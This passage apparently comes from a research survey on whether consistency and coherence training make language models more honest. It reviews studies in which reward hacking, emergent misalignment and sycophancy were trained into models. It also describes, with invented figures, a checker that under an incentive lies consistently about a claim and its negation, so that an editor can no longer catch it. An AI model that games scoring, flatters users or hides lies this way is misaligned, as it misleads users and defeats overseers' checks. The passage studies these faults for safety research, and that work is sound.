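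*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account with the same condition, in which training a model on its own most coherent behavior works when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of the process that generates the right answers. Someone who wants to know whether a model is honest can't assume that this condition holds.

Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Each label marked which of two replies was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and the assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels. The comparison doesn't isolate honesty, because one label covered all three qualities and another model did the scoring.

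### When consistency training strengthened a fault

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether training a model to agree with itself removes bad behavior. They used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and began by training a fault into each:

- *Reward hacking*, meaning that the model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases.
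- *Emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer, here risky financial advice, leads to harmful answers on other subjects.
- A *spurious correlation*, in which the model treats the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign that the review is positive.
- Sycophancy, which they induced with about 20 arithmetic problems in which the model confirmed a user's correct answer. They then tested whether it would confirm wrong ones.

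They then applied one of seven consistency methods and measured the fault again. Five of the methods have the model generate answers to new prompts, select or revise them, and train on the results. The other two train the model to respond the same way with and without misleading text in the prompt. The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion parameters.

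| Method | What it does | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Keeps the likeliest of three answers | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | Generates answers in three ways and keeps the one a ranking model prefers | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view | Keeps an answer that matches one given step by step or as JSON | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
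| Self-refinement | Has the model revise its draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | Adds the model's own score to its answer | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Output matching | Matches predictions with and without the misleading text | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Activation matching | Matches activations with and without the misleading text | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| Average rate before | | 76.1% | 18.0% | 40.3% | 77.6% |

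Results varied so much between runs that the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Africa and Mani therefore also counted the runs in which a fault became less common. With the 70-billion-parameter models included, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, the spurious correlation in 50% and sycophancy in 25%. After correction for multiple tests, the change was significant for six of the 28 combinations of method and fault. The two matching methods reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, while self-confidence and activation matching made sycophancy worse.

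The large reductions may have come with a large loss of general ability. After output and activation matching, the models scored 0.26 and 0.28 on MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing scores 0.25, compared with an average of about 0.52 after the other methods. A model that can no longer do much will also exploit fewer flaws in scoring. But a breakdown by model gives averages too low to match these figures, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

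#### Why reward hacking fell and sycophancy rose

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behavior that varies and strengthens behavior that is stable. Reward hacking took many forms, such as repeating a question to raise a count or guessing the test cases, whereas the sycophantic answers mostly followed one template of approval and praise. To measure this, they compared the labels that an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced for the same prompts. The difference was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. That fits the explanation, but comparing two models doesn't directly measure how stable the behavior is within one.

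With 70-billion-parameter models, however, reward hacking became more common in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models exploit scoring more coherently. That would make the result consistent with the explanation, but they proposed it after seeing the result and had only one random seed for each setting.

They also examined how selecting answers could cause the changes. Keeping the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault worse if higher-scoring answers have it more often, and reduces it if they have it less often. In most cases the score had little relation to the fault, and keeping a single answer without selection reduced reward hacking about as well. Much of the reduction therefore seems to come from training on the model's own answers, whether or not they are consistent.

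Selection or revision may matter more for sycophancy. As a control, Africa and Mani trained models on their own most likely answers. Sycophancy changed by −0.7 points, compared with an average of +4.1 for the five methods that generate answers. But in direct comparisons, only multi-view training differed significantly from the control.

The rise in sycophancy is also less general than the title suggests. It averaged 19.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which was a base model before the fault was added, but −0.2 for the instruction-tuned version. Since the average across all five models is 4.1, the other three must average less than 1. The count of runs may exaggerate the problem too, because it includes runs with no change among those where the fault didn't fall. Many models already agreed with most wrong answers, which left little room for a rise.

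Africa and Mani conclude that preference training protects a model against this effect. The protection applied only to sycophancy, since reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both versions of Llama. But instruction-tuned models have usually also had supervised fine-tuning, so we can't tell from this comparison which stage helped. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and repeating safety tests afterwards.

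### When consistency training reduced sycophancy

Earlier studies used the two matching methods to reduce sycophancy. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer questions with no hint about the right option. They then added a user's suggestion to each question and trained the model to give its original answer. They chose the suggested option at random, so the model couldn't do well by always agreeing or always disagreeing.

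Before training, a user's suggestion of a wrong option made the model choose it more often, by 23 percentage points on new tasks. After training, the increase was 3 points, compared with 16 for a control model trained on its own answers to questions without suggestions. Across eight other kinds of bias that the training hadn't included, the average effect fell from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 for the control. The model gave way after "Are you sure?" 17% of the time, down from 50%, but its tendency to change a verdict when two options swapped places barely changed.

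These results bear on honesty because GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanations almost never mentioned the user's suggestion, even though it had influenced the answers. In a manual check of cases where the model had chosen the suggested option, 4% of the explanations mentioned the suggestion. The training weakened the suggestion's influence but didn't teach the model to disclose it.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared matching outputs with matching activations. Matching outputs protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. Matching activations barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests.

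Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with their own results to how their models behaved before training. Matching trains a model to answer a question that includes a user's opinion as it answers the plain question, which helps if the plain answer is sound. They say their models were already sycophantic, so the answers to plain questions were often sycophantic too. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their published example, in which the plain question asks for a greatest common divisor and gives no opinion to agree with. The training method may also matter, since Chua and colleagues trained on whole responses, whereas Africa and Mani describe matching predictions over the ending that the two texts share. If matching damaged the models' abilities, some may also have become unable to tell that the user's arithmetic was wrong.

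#### What each kind of training compares

None of these methods trains a model on claims and their negations. Pres and colleagues describe the difference as one between *invariance* and *equivariance*. Invariance means that the answer should stay the same when only the user's opinion changes. Equivariance means that the answer should change to match when the question is changed to one about a contradictory statement, so a confidence of p in a claim should become 1 − p for its negation.

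| What training compares | What it requires | Which of the four checkers comply |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | Confidences that sum to 1 | All four |
| One question with different opinions from the editor | The same confidence | All except the one that repeats the editor's view |
| Several answers to an identical prompt | The same answer | All four |

Neither invariance nor the complement rule implies the other. For example, a checker that assigns 0.7 to every claim satisfies invariance but breaks the complement rule. The work by Chua and colleagues is therefore not evidence that negation training reduces sycophancy, and Africa and Mani's work is not evidence that it increases sycophancy. A developer could train for both requirements, but the checker that reverses the truth and the one that always assigns 0.5 would still meet them.

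The last row of the table may help explain why some methods did not remove sycophancy. If the prompt includes an editor's opinion, every sampled answer can follow it, and the answers will agree with each other perfectly.

### Testing a trained model

A fair test compares at least three versions of a model: the original, one trained on the same facts without a coherence penalty, and one trained with it. The test needs the second version because further training alone can change a model's behavior, as it did in the control by Chua and colleagues.

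#### New forms of negation

If training used "not" to form negations, the tester should also try the other wordings described earlier. If the model's confidences in a claim and its negation add up to 1 only for the trained wording, this shows that the model has learned a pattern in the text. Adding up to 1 for every wording shows a more general skill, but it isn't evidence of honesty, because a dishonest model can make its stated confidences add up just as well.

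Tests of this kind on negation-trained models have had mixed results. When Dragonevskiy's version of Phi-3.5-mini was given an unfamiliar phrase for negation, its confidence in a claim and in the claim's negation usually still added up to close to 1. But the model that Calanzone and colleagues trained on the negation rule alone failed when the answer words changed.

#### New ways for users to state an opinion

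The six questions described earlier separate acquiescence from sycophancy. The opinions should take forms that training didn't include, such as a quoted expert or a decision the user has already made, and some users should be right. If the pair deviation falls but the user's influence stays the same, training has made the model's confidence more consistent without making the model less deferential. It is a better sign if the user's influence also falls, provided the model still responds to real evidence.

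In a related result, Dragonevskiy found that the betting penalty narrowed the gap between Russian and English formats, which present the same claim in different ways. But changing the language doesn't express a user's opinion, so this result doesn't settle the question of the user's influence.

#### Accuracy and discrimination

A checker can become coherent by reversing the truth, which shows up as low accuracy on new claims, or by answering 0.5 to everything, which shows up as poor discrimination between true and false claims. The tester should score plain claims and negations separately, so that gains on one can't hide losses on the other. More coherent models also tend to be more accurate, but this doesn't show that training a model to be coherent will make it more accurate.

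The effect of negation training on accuracy depended on what else the training included. Accuracy on facts fell when Calanzone and colleagues used the negation rule alone, and when Dragonevskiy trained a small Qwen model with the betting penalty but no truth term. The Qwen model lost no accuracy when its training included the truth term.

Higher accuracy doesn't prove honesty either, since the model may have learned more. The model's errors help show whether it is honest, because an honest model with a misconception will state it to every user, while a model that aims to please will state it to only some.

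#### Agreement between readouts

If training has changed what the model represents as true, first-token probabilities, written numbers, sampled answers and a probe should all move in the same direction. If only the readout used in training has changed, the model has probably just learned a way of answering. CCS is a poor probe for this test because it searches for the same property that the training imposed. A probe trained on labelled claims is better, though its labels reflect what people know rather than what the model represents as true.

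*Represented but misread* comes close to this test, since fine-tuning brought the models' answers into line with what probes had already found in their activations. It also shows that a mismatch between answers and activations isn't always a lie, because those models had only misread "not".

#### A reason to misstate the answer

The most direct test of honesty gives a model an incentive to answer falsely. The tester first chooses claims on which the model's neutral answers are stable across wordings and readouts, then adds an incentive that has no bearing on whether the claims are true. Suppose the cutting doesn't support a sentence, and the checker is told that the publisher will stop using the checker unless it approves more sentences. The table shows invented figures for the checker's confidence that the cutting supports the sentence and its confidence that the cutting doesn't.

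| Checker | No incentive | Incentive to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 and 0.90 | 0.80 and 0.90 |
| More coherent only | 0.15 and 0.85 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| More coherent and more honest | 0.15 and 0.85 | 0.15 and 0.85 |

Under the incentive, the untrained checker misstates its confidence in the claim but not in the negation. Its answers sum to 1.70, so an editor who asks both questions can see that something is wrong. The checker in the second row has learned to misstate both, and its answers sum to exactly 1. A coherence penalty can produce this result because it penalizes a lie about only one of the two statements but not a consistent lie about both. Training could then remove one of the signs an editor might have used to catch the model.

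The third row would be good evidence of honesty, especially if the answers also stayed the same under incentives that the training didn't include. It would not be proof, since a model might recognize the test and behave well only there. A checker that does change its answer may not be trying to deceive anyone, because it may have taken the publisher's remark as an instruction to play a role. Clearly asking for its own view of the cutting helps to rule this out.

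None of the results described here for negation-trained models include such a test. Burns and colleagues misled a model with bad examples but gave it nothing to gain from lying, and Africa and Mani say they didn't test deceptive models. Some of Dragonevskiy's trained versions differ only in whether they were trained with the betting penalty, so they would allow a clean comparison. The tester would first have to check that the version without the penalty gives false answers when it has a reason to. If it doesn't, the comparison can't show whether coherence training makes a model more honest.
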